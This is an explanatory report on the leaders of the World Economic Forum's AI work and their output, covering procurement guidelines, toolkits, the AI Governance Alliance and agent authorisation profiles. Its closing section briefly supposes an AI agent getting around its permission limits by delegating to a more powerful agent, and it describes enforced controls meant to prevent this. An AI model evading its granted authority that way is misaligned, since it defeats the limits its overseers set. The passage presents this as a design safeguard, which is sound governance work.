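# Who has led the World Economic Forum's AI work: Kay Firth-Butterfield, Cathy Li and their colleagues

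## The Forum's AI posts and who has held them since 2017

The World Economic Forum (the Forum) is a not-for-profit foundation based near Geneva. It is best known for the meeting of political and business leaders it holds each January in Davos, Switzerland. Since 2017 it has had staff working on artificial intelligence. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a British barrister, headed that work until 2023, and Cathy Li, a former media executive, has headed it since.

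Klaus Schwab, a German engineer and economist, founded the Forum in 1971. It now has six offices, 11 thematic centres and more than 1,000 staff, according to the World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026). Companies pay for most of this. The members are large corporations from around the world, according to *World Economic Forum*, a profile on the digital policy website Digital Watch. The annual report lists income from membership, partnership and registration fees, and from donations, some of which the donors restrict to one purpose. Alois Zwinggi, the Forum's president and chief executive, reported a record 973 partners in 2025–2026. Some of the companies close to the Forum sell AI. Its Board of Trustees includes Marc Benioff of Salesforce and Julie Sweet of Accenture, alongside public officials such as Christine Lagarde of the European Central Bank.

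The Forum has no legislative or regulatory power, and its publications bind no one, including its own members. It brings people together and publishes what they agree on, so its guidance on AI has an effect only where a government or company decides to use it. Companies, governments, academics and civil society groups draft much of that guidance together. The Forum attaches a disclaimer to such publications, which in its *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) states that the findings "do not necessarily represent the views of the World Economic Forum". It is therefore risky to credit a Forum document to whoever was in charge of AI when it came out. Signed articles are a better guide to what Firth-Butterfield or Li thinks, although colleagues often share the byline.

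### Two heads of AI

The Forum's AI work began at its technology policy centre, the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR). According to the World Economic Forum (2024), it opened the centre in San Francisco in 2017 and soon added centres in Japan and India. The title of the top AI post has changed twice since then.

| Period | Post | Holder | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to the first half of 2023 | Head of AI and Machine Learning | Kay Firth-Butterfield | C4IR |
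| By June 2023 to 2025 | Head of AI, Data and Metaverse | Cathy Li | C4IR |
| By the end of 2025 to the present | Head, Centre for AI Excellence | Cathy Li | Centre for AI Excellence |

Firth-Butterfield had been a barrister, mediator, part-time judge and professor in the United Kingdom before she moved to Texas to teach. In 2014, she told The Daily Texan, a student newspaper, she was on the same flight as the chief executive of an AI company who was worried about the technology he was creating. By the time they landed, he had offered her a job setting up an ethics advisory panel. The job, at the start-up Lucid, made her, in her words, "the world's first AI ethics officer". She then ran a body called AI-Global until the Forum hired her, according to her conference biography, CogX's *Kay Firth-Butterfield*.

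Li joined the Forum in 2018, a year after Firth-Butterfield. She had previously worked in advertising. According to her official profile, the World Economic Forum's *Cathy Li*, she had been a partner at GroupM, the media investment arm of the British group WPP, and had worked on digital strategy, data analytics and financial communications in London, New York and Beijing. At the Forum she worked on the media industry, on digital safety (efforts to reduce harmful content online) and on the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds that technology companies were then promoting. Li already worked at the Forum when she took the AI post, and she and Firth-Butterfield were colleagues for about five years.

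### The handover in 2023

In January 2023 the Forum set up a non-profit in Austin, Texas, the Centre for Trustworthy Technology, as an associate of C4IR. The consulting firm Deloitte (2023) announced on 17 January that it was a founding sponsor, along with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The centre focused on the responsible production and use of new technologies, including AI. Firth-Butterfield later led it.

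Neither Firth-Butterfield nor the Forum seems to have published an exact date or a reason for her move. A speakers' agency profile, *Kay Firth-Butterfield*, dates her time as the Forum's head of AI from 2017 to 2023. By June 2023 she was appearing in a Forum document as executive director of the Austin centre, so she must have left the Forum's staff in the first half of that year. Biographies that have her running the centre in 2020 are wrong, since it did not yet exist. She does not seem to have fallen out with the Forum, as she went to an organisation it had just created and contributed to its next large AI event. By the end of 2023 she had also become chief executive of Good Tech Advisory, a consultancy, according to another agency's profile, Champions Speakers' *Kay Firth-Butterfield*.

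That event was a summit on generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images and other content. ChatGPT had come out five months earlier. More than 100 people met from 26 to 28 April at C4IR's offices in the Presidio in San Francisco. The Forum hosted the summit in partnership with AI Commons. The four co-chairs were Amir Banifatemi, director of AI Commons; Pascale Fung of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology; Francesca Rossi of IBM; and Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela of LinkedIn. The contributors included staff from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and ByteDance, staff from the governments of Singapore, Denmark and the United States, and academics such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley.

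In June 2023 the Forum published the outcome, *The Presidio Recommendations on Responsible Generative AI*. Of its 30 recommendations, 16 deal with how companies develop and release AI systems. The paper recommends that developers test systems for each use as well as against general benchmarks, and that they employ "red teams" (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) from varied backgrounds. Under the recommendations, companies should also trace and document where AI-generated content comes from, people should know when they are dealing with a machine, and legislators should revisit copyright law.

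Five more recommendations concern research and international cooperation. Researchers and companies should share an open registry of models, tools and benchmarks, and policy-makers should consider a global initiative on AI governance. The remaining nine concern society: support for workers displaced by AI, AI expertise inside governments, computing resources for poorer countries, and datasets for languages that AI systems serve badly.

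The thirteenth item, the most demanding, calls for a step-by-step review of AI models before and after release, comparable to clinical trials or the checks on new cars, with an independent auditor or an international agency to oversee it. A certification or licensing system "could be used" as well. A company that accepted this would give up some control over when it releases a product. Other items are much less demanding; one is a call to "foster holistic thought approaches". The Forum describes the list as the consensus of the participants, but it contains no deadlines or order of priority, and nobody committed to carrying any of it out.

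On 15 June the Forum launched the AI Governance Alliance (AIGA), a membership body meant to build on the summit's recommendations. The announcement (World Economic Forum, 2023) set three priorities, which were safe systems and technologies, sustainable applications and transformation, and resilient governance and regulation. Jeremy Jurgens, the managing director in charge of C4IR, spoke for the Forum. The four outside endorsements came from senior executives at Microsoft, Google, Meta and IBM, all of which had their own generative AI to sell or promote. This was a narrow group for a body meant to bring business together with governments and civil society.

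Li made the case for the alliance in *We must come together to ensure an AI future*, an article she wrote with Jurgens the same month. They acknowledged that the United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and others had already proposed principles for AI, and that several countries were working on regulation. They called these efforts promising but insufficient, because generative AI was developing so quickly and reaching so far that only worldwide cooperation between governments and companies could deal with it. The risks they described ranged from job losses and malicious use to systems that do not share human values, and they worried that the benefits would go mainly to people who were already well off. The article gives no reason to think that an alliance with the companies would move any faster than governments do, although its argument and the Forum's whole model depend on this.

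The article includes several of the summit's requests, including shared terminology, benchmarks and traceability. The independent auditor and the licensing system are missing from both the article and the launch announcement. Within two months of the summit, the Forum's public case for the alliance had dropped the proposal that would have constrained companies most, though two short texts are limited evidence.

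The contributor pages of the Presidio document, which preserve the job titles of the time, already list Li as head of AI, data and metaverse, deputy head of C4IR and a member of the Forum's executive committee. Titles beside old articles on the Forum's website are less reliable, because the site tends to show an author's latest job. The new leader and the new subject thus arrived within the same few months, so their effects on the Forum's work are difficult to separate.

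### A separate centre for AI

AI remained one of C4IR's subjects for about two more years. In April 2025 the World Economic Forum's web page *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* still included the alliance. By the end of that year Li was signing as head of a new Centre for AI Excellence, for instance in *From experimentation to infrastructure* (Li, 2025), a review of the year's developments. The Forum probably created the new centre in the second half of 2025.

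The Forum appears to have renamed the old centre at about the same time. The World Economic Forum's current profile, *Jeremy Jurgens*, lists him as head of a Centre for Frontier Technologies and Innovation. A link in the Forum's *Why cybersecurity and physical autonomous AI must be governed together* (2026) shows that the centre's web address still contained the words "fourth industrial revolution" in October 2026. The network of more than 20 affiliated centres has kept the old name and belongs to Jurgens's centre, not Li's. It is still growing. At Davos in January 2026, the Forum and Imperial College London agreed to open a British centre for "AI-driven innovation". *New UK Centre for AI-Driven Innovation launched at World Economic Forum* (Wilson, 2026) reported that this centre would join the network.

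Li's centre runs AIGA, now called the AI Global Alliance, and several other projects. These include the Global Coalition for Digital Safety, which tries to reduce harmful content online, and a project that brings regulators and companies together to discuss how to govern new technologies. Li does not run all of the Forum's AI work. The annual report lists the project on AI and cybersecurity under the Centre for Cybersecurity, and the one on AI in banking and finance under the Centre for Financial and Monetary Systems.

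The Forum gives her title as "Senior Director, Centre for AI Excellence" in the heading of her profile, but calls her the centre's head in the text below. "Senior Director" may be her staff grade and "Head" her job. The most recent dated evidence, the Forum's leadership list published on 1 September 2026, gives her title as "Head, Centre for AI Excellence".

### The managing directors and the project leads

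Jurgens has been at the Forum far longer than either head of AI. He arrived in 1999, after jobs at Microsoft, the clothing company Patagonia and the Japanese finance ministry, and has since run the Forum's China office and the Davos meeting. He joined the Managing Board, the Forum's top executive body, in October 2016 while he was chief information and interaction officer, as the World Economic Forum (2016) announced. By January 2023 he was head of C4IR, which put him above the AI post both before and after the handover. The September 2026 leadership list still includes him on the Managing Board. *Jeremy Jurgen*, a page from the speakers' bureau HiCue Speakers, describes him as a "former" managing director, but it is undated and misspells his surname, so it is weak evidence. He could still have left since September.

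Stephan Mergenthaler, a former researcher at think tanks in Berlin and London, used to head the Forum's Strategic Intelligence practice, which maps global trends for members. He is now a managing director and the chief technology officer. In that role he oversees the Forum's "global portfolio of AI initiatives", according to his Coursera teaching profile, *Stephan Mergenthaler*. Responsibility for AI at the level of managing director therefore seems to have passed from Jurgens to Mergenthaler when the work left C4IR. This is an inference from job titles, since Li's profile does not mention whom she reports to.

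The people who ran individual projects are less visible. Arunima Sarkar worked under Firth-Butterfield, and the two wrote an article with Theodoros Evgeniou and C. Zimmerman to introduce the Forum's toolkit for senior executives. INSEAD Knowledge lists the article on its *Kay Firth-Butterfield* page. In the Presidio document, Benjamin Larsen, Hubert Halopé and Lucia Velasco each have the title "Lead, Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". Another contributor, Supheakmungkol Sarin, was head of data and AI ecosystems.

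## Kay Firth-Butterfield: standards for those who buy and use AI

In 2018 Firth-Butterfield used the example of AI toys to explain her work in Business Insider's *This former judge is heading the World Economic Forum's approach to AI*. She said such a toy could learn how a child thinks and teach the child accordingly. It could also collect everything the child said from first words to adulthood, which she called "an issue that we really have to solve".

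According to the interview's headline, she thought regulation unlikely. In the interview she also argued that it was usually second best to standards set by governments and industry. She said governance had to keep pace with AI, and standards are faster to write than laws and easier to change. They would deal with bias, privacy and transparency, and would settle who is legally accountable when a system does harm. She made an exception for children, disabled people and the elderly, whom governments would probably have to protect with formal regulation.

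The best argument for her approach is that organisations buy AI long before legislators finish regulating it. The European Union proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and adopted it in 2024, with many of the duties starting later. In those years hospitals, police forces and employers were signing contracts. With or without good advice, they had to decide which data the supplier could see, who would check the results and who would answer for mistakes. Governments also have power as customers. OECD countries spend about 12% of GDP on buying goods and services, according to the World Economic Forum's *Unpacking AI Procurement in a Box* (2022), so a supplier has good reason to meet a government's conditions even where no law requires it.

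### Guidelines for governments

The Forum's project on government buying of AI began in November 2018, according to the Forum's *Overview*. A first version of the guidelines came out in September 2019. VentureBeat's *U.K., Salesforce, and World Economic Forum debut AI procurement guidelines for governments* (2019) reported that the Forum called them the first for any national government. The finished version, the Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box*, followed in June 2020.

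Firth-Butterfield headed the team but was not one of the five lead authors, who were Eddan Katz, who led the project at the Forum; Sabine Gerdon, on secondment from the British government's Office for AI; Julián Torres Santeli, on secondment from Deloitte; Gordon Morrison of the software company Splunk; and Emilie LeGrand, a student fellow from McGill University. A fellow from Salesforce also worked on the project. Companies that sell technology and advice to governments thus helped write the advice on how governments should buy. This shows in several of the model examples, which come from Google Cloud, and in the sample framework for managing data, which is Deloitte's. But the guidelines also contain advice that suppliers would not have chosen, such as that buyers should avoid depending on one vendor, aim to own the data and consider a right to independent audits.

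The guidelines are for policy officials, procurement officers, data specialists and suppliers. They aim to make officials both more careful and less hesitant about buying AI, two goals that can conflict. According to the World Economic Forum's *Unlocking Public Sector Artificial Intelligence* project page, officials tend to put off buying AI or stick to a few suppliers they know.

A buyer starts by working out how risky the purchase is. The companion workbook, also part of the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020), has eight yes-or-no questions for this, such as whether the system will use sensitive data and whether a person must check its output. A spam filter needs few safeguards, while a system for policing or social services needs close attention to all ten guidelines.

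The workbook's most complete example is a purchase by Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency. The agency supervises the MOT, a test of safety and exhaust emissions that most vehicles over three years old must have. Every year 66,000 testers carry out 40 million tests in 23,000 garages. The agency wanted to know which garages were testing badly so it could inspect them first.

| Guideline | What the agency did |
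|---|---|
| 1. Describe the problem and leave the solution open | Set out its problems and the outcomes it wanted, without asking for AI |
| 2. Define the public benefit and assess the risks first | Aimed for better enforcement at lower cost, but learned that AI was an option only from the bids, so it cannot have assessed the risks of AI beforehand |
| 3. Fit the purchase into government strategy | Not reported |
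| 4. Put relevant laws and codes in the request for bids | Not reported |
| 5. Check what data there is and who may use it | Used test records it already held; suppliers saw some of them but had no access off site |
| 6. Look for bias and other limits in the data | Not reported, though it checked the model against garages it already knew to be at fault |
| 7. Use a team with varied skills and backgrounds | Trained its own staff and recruited experts |
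| 8. Keep the system explainable and people accountable | Made explaining the model a priority and left the decision to act on a score to a person |
| 9. Plan for testing and support over the system's life | Did not plan fully for this, and had to work out a plan with the suppliers later |
| 10. Keep competition open and avoid dependence on one supplier | Held an open day for suppliers, hired more than one and kept the intellectual property |

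One supplier built the model and another tested it. The model sorts garages by their behaviour, including how long their tests take and whether the results are as expected. Each garage gets a risk score, and examiners focus on those with the highest scores. The examiners' preparation time for a visit fell by 50%. Disciplinary action against garages also increased, which matters more for road safety, but the workbook gives no figure for it.

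The agency already had these results by June 2020, so it had probably chosen its suppliers before even the draft guidelines existed. If so, someone compared the purchase with the guidelines afterwards, and the example does not show that the guidelines improved anything. It is still good evidence that the ten steps resemble sensible practice and that neglecting the ninth causes trouble.

The workbook uses India's patent office as an example of what a buyer can get wrong. The office required bidders to show models with 75% accuracy, but it did not define accuracy or give them past data to train on. It dropped the requirement after bidders complained.

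The guidelines seem to have had more direct influence in Dubai. The emirate's electricity and water authority had taken five months to choose a supplier for a chatbot that would find management data, and thought this too slow. It then worked with the Forum and the Dubai Future Foundation to design a separate process for buying AI, with a committee of senior staff, template requests for bids and a list of approved suppliers. This substantially changed how the authority buys AI, although the main purpose was speed.

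### Adoption and pilots

Britain came closest to official adoption. On 8 June 2020 the UK government published its own version, *Guidelines for AI procurement*, which credits the Forum's project as its origin. Its ten considerations largely match the Forum's ten guidelines. It is non-binding guidance for central government departments, and other public bodies "may also follow" it.

The World Economic Forum's web page *Pilot* lists the Food Standards Agency and the business department as the British pilot teams but gives no results. The Food Standards Agency later developed an AI tool with a supplier, Cognizant. According to the agency's *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme* record, the tool was meant to help local councils decide which restaurants and shops to inspect first, and using it was optional. Fifteen councils tried it for six weeks in 2022, in a trial that cost £100,000.

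The tool never went into use. The Food Standards Agency's *Developing an AI-based Proof of Concept that prioritises businesses* (June 2023) attributes this to "multiple reasons and competing priorities". The blogger aodhanlutetiae reports in *Algorithm to suggest food inspections abandoned* (2024) that many councils had found their own ways to clear the backlog of inspections left by the pandemic, and that the agency said automation raised too many ethical questions. The agency had carried out three risk assessments during development, much as the Forum's guidelines recommend. But its account does not mention those guidelines, so the outcome should not be credited to them or blamed on them.

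Two more pilots took place in São Paulo in 2021. The city's metro wanted cameras and sensors on its trains to predict track faults, which had caused 1,840 minutes of disruption in four years. The Forum's Brazilian centre adapted a Canadian questionnaire for the purchase, and the metro published what the Forum describes as Brazil's first algorithmic impact assessment, a structured review of the harm a system might do. In the other pilot, staff at the Hospital das Clínicas, Brazil's largest hospital complex, worked on connecting more than 60 computer systems. The combined data has helped to train a model that checks lung X-rays for signs of COVID-19. The World Economic Forum's 2022 paper on the pilots has no results for the metro's system, and the hospital's work involved preparing data more than buying AI.

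The same paper lists pilots in Britain, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and India, and interest from Israel and Japan. In the foreword, Firth-Butterfield and her co-signatories describe the guidelines as "successfully implemented globally". The paper itself is more cautious, stating that "more evidence is needed" before anyone can conclude that government buying pushes the market towards ethical AI.

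### Toolkits for directors and executives

Firth-Butterfield wanted company leaders to take the same responsibility as government buyers. While she was head of AI at the Forum, MIT Sloan Management Review asked a panel of experts whether responsible AI belonged on the top management agenda, and she strongly agreed that it did. She wrote that every company would become an AI company, with AI "maybe hiring employees and making countless decisions". Companies that used it irresponsibly would face lawsuits, lose customers or make less profit. She added that employees did not need to know how AI worked, just as drivers can know not to switch off an airbag without knowing how it works.

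The Forum produced two toolkits, one for boards of directors and one for senior executives. The board toolkit, *Empowering AI Leadership*, has 13 modules that correspond to the usual board committees and concerns. Seven are about strategy, and the others cover subjects such as ethics, risk and audit. Under the governance module, directors have to make sure that the company has a structure for setting objectives and monitoring performance, and that they get enough information to oversee it. The Forum published the executive toolkit under the same main title on 12 January 2022 (World Economic Forum, 2022). It is meant to help executives understand how AI affects their own jobs, ask the right questions and recognise the trade-offs. Firth-Butterfield's co-authors on the article that introduced this toolkit presumably helped to write it.

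There seems to be no public record of how many companies have used either toolkit, or of what they did differently as a result. Her argument for them relies on the company's self-interest, so it works only if bad practice harms the company. If a hiring system rejects older applicants and none of them finds out, the company won't be sued or lose customers over it.

### Children and smart toys

The toys mentioned in the 2018 interview became the subject of a separate project. On 29 March 2022 the World Economic Forum (2022) published its "AI for Children Toolkit", with a checklist for companies and a guide for parents. Young people, technologists, academics and business leaders wrote the toolkit together, according to The Living Library's *Artificial Intelligence for Children*.

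The World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence for Children* (2022) gives product teams detailed advice. For instance, it warns that a product that makes a child feel excluded can damage the child's confidence, and that designers tend to think only of accessibility when they consider inclusion. The parents' guide explains what sensors collect and what to consider before buying. The most concrete proposal is a label for every AI product, similar to the nutritional information on food. It would appear on the box and online through a QR code, and would briefly explain how the AI works and what options the user has.

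The Forum had launched the Smart Toy Awards in 2021 to give companies a reason to take part. The judges later included the toolkit's principles in their criteria, and winners could advertise that they had gone beyond what the law required, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why AI companies should develop child-friendly toys and how to incentivize them* (2022). The United Arab Emirates hosted the second round in November 2022. The awards are the clearest use of the toolkit, and it is unclear whether any manufacturer prints the label.

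An award rewards good companies but does nothing about bad ones. Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups, took part in the 2022 event and used it to criticise many smart toys. Its *Unsafe smart toys are no fun way to play* named poor security, hidden marketing and the sharing of children's secrets with third parties. Firth-Butterfield had said in 2018 that children would probably need formal regulation, but what her team produced for them was voluntary, like the rest of its work. Legislators eventually addressed risks to children. The Dubai Future Foundation's *Smart Toy Awards 2022 Outcomes Report* (2023) notes that the EU's AI Act deals with the manipulation of vulnerable people, such as by voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behaviour in children.

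### The case against voluntary toolkits

A voluntary toolkit binds nobody, and few people seem to have checked whether it works. Two years after publishing the procurement guidelines, the Forum was still proposing ways to measure them. Its suggested indicators include the number of workshops, active participants and media articles. Some are more useful, such as how often someone will audit the system each year. None measures whether the system a government bought works well or treats people fairly.

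Rules for buying AI also don't cover systems that governments build themselves. Public bodies in Brazil had built at least 33 of 44 AI tools themselves, according to figures in the Forum's 2022 paper, and US federal agencies had built more than half of theirs. The paper recommends impact assessments for these systems too, but a government that builds its own tool has no supplier to pressure.

The best reply to the objection that the guidelines are voluntary is that a supplier is legally bound by any guideline the buyer writes into their contract. This requires no new legislation. Dubai's utility, for example, put a ban on sharing its data with outsiders into the contract for its chatbot. Katz also argued, in Global Government Forum's *UK government to test AI procurement guidelines* (2019), that voluntary standards can prepare the way for policy once enough people use them. Britain's official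 guidance the next year supports him to some extent.

Uptake also depends on how a government delivers its advice. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Case studies* reports that Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has found it works well to put its AI guidance and model clauses into the online marketplace and request forms that officials already use.

These replies are fairly convincing for governments, which sign contracts and have to account for public money. They are much weaker for the toolkits aimed at boards, executives and toymakers, because a company that adopts one is accountable only to itself for following it.

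### Her views since 2023

More recently, Firth-Butterfield has pointed to the courts as an answer to that problem. She said in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* in January 2026 that there was little regulation "to speak of, especially in the United States", but that more and more people were ending up in court over AI-related negligence. For example, she said, British lawyers who file documents containing invented cases or facts risk a fine, the loss of their licence or even prison, and the head of the firm is liable too. The developers of the big models might be too big to fail, she said, but "a company using AI unwisely is not". She concluded that companies have to understand the risks and govern themselves.

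This makes her case for company toolkits stronger than it was in 2018, because companies that ignore good practice can now face consequences in court. However, a court acts only after the harm is done, and only if the victim knows about it and can afford to sue.

Her main practical advice is to train all employees. She told The Innovator that leaving them to train themselves is a mistake because "they don't know what they don't know". She was especially worried about staff who put a model's errors into company records, where others would rely on them. She also advised checking the output, and claimed that generative AI is wrong "up to 60% of the time". That figure can only be true of some models on some tasks, but her advice does not depend on it.

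Her book, *Co-existing with AI: Work, Love and Play in a Changing World*, appeared the same month. It is an introduction for employees, customers and citizens, organised around Shakespeare's seven ages of man. The chapter on infancy draws on her work on toys at the Forum. In the chapter on soldiers, she calls for a new Geneva Convention because she thinks the present one does not cover autonomous weapons. The chapter on business covers the legal consequences of irresponsible use. She now writes of "wise" rather than "responsible" use. She explained in CEO Monthly's *Coexisting With AI* that nobody likes a lecture about ethics, but that companies listen when they hear that precautions will save them money.

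She also advises Fortune 500 companies for a living, and told The Innovator that employers should give the book to their staff. She has a financial interest in companies believing they need training and better governance. That interest does not explain her opinions, since she was already warning of lawsuits and asking for training when she worked for the Forum.

She still thinks, as she did in 2018, that whoever uses AI should answer for it, and she still tells organisations to question their suppliers closely. Her attitude to regulation has changed more. In 2018 she presented standards as the better choice in most cases. By 2026 she was complaining that the lack of regulation "is making things harder" for companies, which now had to govern themselves because legislators had not acted.

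In a 2025 profile by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, she also discussed the companies that are trying to build superintelligent AI. She thought "we the people and our elected governments" should decide whether to build it, rather than "commerce". She had made a related point on the podcast The Human Show in February 2020, when she called dialogue with the population essential to ethical AI. Standards for buyers cannot settle whether such a system is built, because a government acting as a customer can only refuse to buy it afterwards. To stop a company from building one, the government would need a law or a treaty, and the profile does not mention which she would support.

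## Cathy Li: responsible adoption through an alliance of members

Firth-Butterfield wrote for organisations that were deciding whether to buy an AI system. By the time Li took over, many people were not waiting for that decision. She told The Innovator in autumn 2024 that employees were already using generative AI products at work and that their employers had to set up rules and committees in a hurry. She therefore thought the key task was to encourage responsible adoption.

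Li still argues for doing this through an alliance mostly because it is faster, as she did in her 2023 article with Jurgens. When a technology like this arrives, she said, there is typically an "information black box" of six to twelve months. A government can pay for training, but it first has to work out which training it needs and who the real experts are. Even a brilliant AI researcher may not be able to answer a ministry's questions. Li wants officials, executives and developers to learn from one another from the start, which she called "a shortcut".

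This is a good argument. The companies that build AI models know things about them that nobody else does, and an official who never talks to those companies is likely to write rules for outdated products. The argument is strongest for small and poor countries, which have few specialists and the most to lose if they adopt AI late. A country without computing power or models in its own languages will miss many of the benefits in medicine and education, however good its rules are. In ET Edge Insights' *From short-term risks to long-term impacts, WEF's Cathy Li discusses AI governance*, an interview apparently from early 2024, Li pointed out that most of the powerful models were built on English, Chinese and Spanish. She thought India should be able to build its own.

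She described several problems with generative AI to The Innovator. People knew what went into older kinds of AI and could predict what came out, but nobody can easily trace a generative model's answer back to its data. Liability is also unclear. If a bank builds a chatbot on another company's model and the chatbot misleads a customer, either company might be at fault. National rules also clash, and Li did not want some countries to regulate robustly while others remained "a sort of Wild West". She wanted governments to create formal channels through which companies could help write "flexible and adaptive" rules, partly because companies feared that strict or inconsistent ones would raise their costs and slow adoption.

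Li had sounded more relaxed in the ET Edge interview. She said people had always worried about new technologies and had usually coped: "We invent the tools, so we know how to make them safe." Her later statement that "we don't really know" how large language models work inside is hard to reconcile with this, and is a better reason for having an alliance.

### How the alliance works

AIGA began with three workstreams, one for each of the priorities in its launch announcement. Each published a paper in January 2024, with IBM Consulting and Accenture as partners (World Economic Forum, 2024). One paper compared national approaches to regulation and called for international standards. Another advised companies on adopting generative AI. The third, the Presidio AI Framework, dealt with the safety of the models.

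The framework is an early attempt to address the liability problem. It distinguishes between people who create a model, those who adapt it to a task, those who use it directly and those who use it through an application, according to Digital Watch's *The AI Governance Alliance of the World Economic Forum unveiled the Presidio*. This is meant to clarify which risks each group should deal with and what it should tell the others. The framework also recommends dealing with risks early in a model's development and giving outsiders graded access to models, instead of making them either open or closed.

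Li told The Innovator that AIGA was "not just about governance", and its later workstreams support her claim. In 2024 it added one that helps governments review their national AI strategies against eight components, such as data, computing power and talent. The World Economic Forum's undated web page *AI Global Alliance* lists seven workstreams. Two are about governance and the safety of advanced systems. The other five are about using AI in industry, companies organised around AI, energy, national competitiveness and a recognition programme called MINDS.

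The alliance has grown quickly, although the Forum does not always count the same thing.

| Date | Organisations | Individuals | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparently early 2024 | Over 200 | 150 | ET Edge Insights |
| Autumn 2024 | Over 390 | Not given | The Innovator |
| Undated, after the change of name | Over 600 | Over 1,200 | World Economic Forum |

The World Economic Forum's *Initiatives* page, also undated, lists "400+ public and private partners" for all the large projects of Li's centre combined. The other page gives a higher number for the alliance alone, so the 400+ figure is probably older or counted differently.

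A company has to be a member of the Forum to join the alliance. Governments, universities and civil society groups take part by invitation. Li said in autumn 2024 that the Forum had invited over 30 governments, but she didn't say how many had accepted.

A few lead authors draft a report, and a much larger working group comments on it. The working group for the October 2024 paper on governing generative AI had over 110 members from 27 countries. Li told The Innovator that the paper also drew on more than 700 written comments, 20 one-on-one interviews and six meetings. She said the most important thing was for the community "to be able to drive consensus". Two of the three lead authors worked for Accenture and the third for the Forum.

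MINDS (Meaningful, Intelligent, Novel, Deployable Solutions) works differently, because companies apply with something they have already built. According to the World Economic Forum's *About the MINDS Programme*, a project must address a real problem, use advanced AI to do something that was not possible before, take a new approach and be ready for use. Accenture is the partner here too. Applicants fill in a survey about their project, and the Forum's staff choose a shortlist for closer review, according to the Forum's *Application Process*. There are two rounds a year.

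The World Economic Forum counts 49 selected projects and 74 "champions" so far, from over 30 countries. For the third round, in June 2026, it announced 26 "pioneers" in a press release (World Economic Forum, 2026) but gave a figure of 16 organisations in an article (World Economic Forum, 2026). One figure may count projects and the other everyone who took part in them.

According to the same article, companies are adopting AI faster than anyone can gather evidence of its results, and MINDS is meant to close that gap. It can do so only partly, because it is a collection of successes. These show a company considering an AI project what is possible and how others did it, but the company also needs to know how often others tried the same thing and failed.

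### Governing generative AI with existing law

*Governance in the Age of Generative AI*, which the World Economic Forum published in October 2024, is the fullest statement of what the alliance wants from governments. Li signed the foreword with Arnab Chakraborty of Accenture. Its main advice is that governments should examine their existing laws closely before they pass new ones. Privacy, copyright, consumer protection and competition law already apply to generative AI, but often awkwardly. For instance, data protection law requires a bank to collect as little personal data as possible, while the rules against money laundering require it to collect a great deal. A regulator has to settle which duty comes first when the bank uses AI to check its customers.

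The paper explains why neither an AI model's maker nor a company that builds on the model can simply be held liable for every harm. The company usually can't see what data went into the model, and the maker can't see what the final users do with it. The paper recommends that governments consider how much control, influence and money each company has, and how able it is to put a harm right. It also recommends better documentation, ways to trace an output to its origin, and "ongoing independent audits". The Presidio summit had earlier proposed an independent auditor, but the paper only recommends that governments encourage such audits.

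Besides regulating, governments could offer tax breaks and grants for responsible practice. They could also prefer suppliers who can demonstrate it, which was Firth-Butterfield's approach. They should train their own officials, watch for new capabilities and test rules on a small scale before applying them widely. The paper warns against copying the technology industry's habit of releasing things first and dealing with the damage later.

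It also calls for international cooperation, including treaties or other agreements to prohibit some uses of generative AI. In *Shaping the future of AI through international collaboration and ethical standards*, an article for the Australian think tank CEDA, Li argued that governments should align their approaches because AI crosses borders. The alliance wants countries to share technical standards and definitions of risks without adopting a single global law. Each country would decide for itself which uses count as "high-risk".

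The paper's weakness is that it leaves the most disputed questions open. It reports what each side says about whether AI developers should pay for the copyrighted work they train on, and asks governments to be clear. It also takes no side on whether to create a new AI agency. Some experts want one for the most capable models, while others fear that a single agency would be easier for the industry to capture. A group of over 110 people, including campaigners and people from Google and several governments, could probably not have agreed on more. The paper is a useful checklist for an official who is new to the subject, but it will not help much with the hard decisions.

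### Deciding what an AI agent may do

The alliance's reports on AI agents are more practical. The Forum wrote the last two with the consulting firm Capgemini. The first, *AI Agents in Action* (World Economic Forum, 2025), came out in November, when 82% of executives planned to adopt agents within three years but most organisations did not know how to evaluate them. It treats an agent's independence and powers as choices for the designer. In an article on the report, the World Economic Forum (2025) gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which finds its own way around but can do little harm. A personal assistant that reads private data and acts for its owner needs much more scrutiny.

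The second, the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), followed in May. It argues that organisations can increasingly describe what an agent is able to do, but have no consistent way to decide what it is allowed to do in a particular job. It defines *autonomy* as the degree to which the agent works out for itself how to reach a goal, and *authority* as its permissions, such as to read files, send messages or make payments. A *consequential event* is an output with a significant impact, such as a legal, financial or safety one.

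An organisation should first ask whether it needs an agent. If it can write down every step in advance, ordinary automation is safer and easier to maintain. An agent makes sense when people can state the goal and the limits but not the steps.

The organisation then fills in an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), which is a written permit for one agent to do one job. The same agent needs a second profile for a second job. The report contains no completed profile, but a hypothetical agent that handles refunds for a shop illustrates the seven sections.

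| Section of the profile | What the shop might record |
|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The agent deals with refund requests only, and a named manager is responsible for it |
| B. Operating context | It reads orders and customers' messages, in two countries |
| C. Authority and consequential events | It may refund up to £50, needs a person's approval above that, and may never change bank details |
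| D. Controls and enforcement | The payment system blocks larger refunds, and staff can switch the agent off |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | The tests it must pass before launch, and again before anyone raises the £50 limit |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Every refund, mistake and change to the agent |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorization | Who approved the agent, and when they must review it |

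Staff complete the profile in three phases: design, deployment and monitoring. The agent cannot move to the next phase until the responsible people have approved the current one. Section D matters most for safety. Telling a model not to refund more than £50 is much less reliable than building a payment system that blocks larger refunds.

Agents can also call on other agents. Under the report's sensible rule, the second agent may then do only what both agents' permissions allow. If the refund agent asks a payments agent with a £500 limit to pay a customer, the refund agent's £50 limit still applies. Otherwise an agent could get around its restrictions by asking a more powerful one for help.

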